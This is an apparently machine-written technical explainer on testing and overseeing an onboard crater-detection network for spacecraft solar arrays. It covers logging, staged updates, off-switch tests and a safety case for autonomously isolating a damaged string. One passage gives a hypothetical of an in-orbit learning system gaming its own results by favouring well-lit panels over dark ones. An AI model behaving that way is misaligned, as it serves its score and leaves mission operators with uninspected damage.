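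Known changes should prompt a retest straight away. A new module can cast shadows on panels that had none before, and a new camera can change how large and sharp every mark appears. Autonomous responses for the affected surfaces should stay off until the team has repeated the relevant tests.

As another check, the software occasionally gives the detector a stored picture of a known crater and blocks any action on the result. A fixed network should give the same picture the same score every time, so a change suggests a fault such as a corrupted weight. This check cannot detect a dirty lens because stored pictures bypass the camera. A small plate with craters made in a laboratory, mounted where the camera can photograph it, would test the lens, the lighting and the network together.

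Engineers on the ground also need logs to reconstruct each decision. Each entry should record the time, the camera's position and settings, the Sun's direction, the software versions, the score and cut-off, the sensor readings, the guard's checks, and any command. An entry might take about a kilobyte, whereas an uncompressed photograph of 6,000 by 4,000 pixels takes 24 megabytes at one byte per pixel. Once analysts approve deleting older pictures, the archive should still keep every picture that led to an action or to an action the guard blocked, plus a random sample of the rest so that investigators can look for missed damage.

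Each update to the network needs new tests. ECSS describes running the new network in parallel while the old one stays in control, then giving the new one a small share of the cases and gradually increasing it. Engineers should compare the two networks crater by crater, because a network that performs better on average may still miss damage that the old one found. ECSS also recommends keeping earlier versions, so that engineers can use them to investigate suspicious results and revert to one if necessary.

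For most space systems, ECSS prefers retraining on the ground to training on board, partly because a system learning in orbit might select actions that improve its own results over actions that help the mission. For example, an inspection spacecraft could keep returning to well-lit panels, where its detector already works well, and leave the dark ones uninspected.

Finally, the team has to test the off switch under difficult conditions, such as an overloaded computer, a failed main radio or an action already under way. NASA requires safety-critical software to reach a known safe state when it stops and to begin in one when it restarts. The team can meet the restart requirement by keeping autonomous responses off until the ground enables them again. NASA also requires at least two independent operator actions to override a software function. This helps prevent accidental commands, but controllers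 need to practise the sequence until they can do it quickly.

### A safety case for isolating a solar string

Isolating one solar string is a good subject for a first safety case because doing so by mistake would remove little power, and ground controllers can usually reverse it. A fast response could also limit a burn like the one that spread almost 40 cm across a space station's solar array.

The claim might be that the spacecraft may isolate a string without ground review if the detector marks new damage on it and the string is hotter than its neighbours, and that fewer than one decision in 10,000 will cause harm. Harm means losing more power than a set limit, worsening the damage, or being unable to reconnect the string. Isolating a healthy string for a few hours would be a nuisance but not count as harm.

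FDIR could isolate an overheating string without a picture. The picture is useful only if it justifies acting on a smaller temperature rise, which would cause too many false alarms by itself. The evidence would have to cover the following points:

| What the team must show | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector and temperature check rarely err together | Tests on panels with laboratory impacts, stains and moving shadows |
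| The software isolates the right string | Photographs of labelled panels, and a brief test of each switch in orbit |
| Mistakes cannot remove too much power | Full testing of a short program that allows only two isolated strings per array without ground approval |
| The ground can reconnect a string | Repeated switching on the ground and in orbit |
| Isolation stops the heating | Tests of damaged panels under a lamp in a vacuum chamber |

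The limit of two strings provides much of the protection for the power supply, because even a long series of false detections could remove only about 2.6% of a station array's current. Engineers can test the limit thoroughly, and it works however badly the network performs.

The weakest assumption is that isolating the string stops the heating. This may be false if the power system isolates strings by short-circuiting them. An impact might also leave metal touching the panel's frame or a neighbouring string, letting current flow along a path the switch does not break. Laboratory tests can miss such faults because they cover only the damage that engineers manage to reproduce.

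The software should therefore keep measuring the temperature after isolating the string. If the string does not begin to cool within a few minutes, the software should alert ground controllers, who could turn the whole array away from the Sun.
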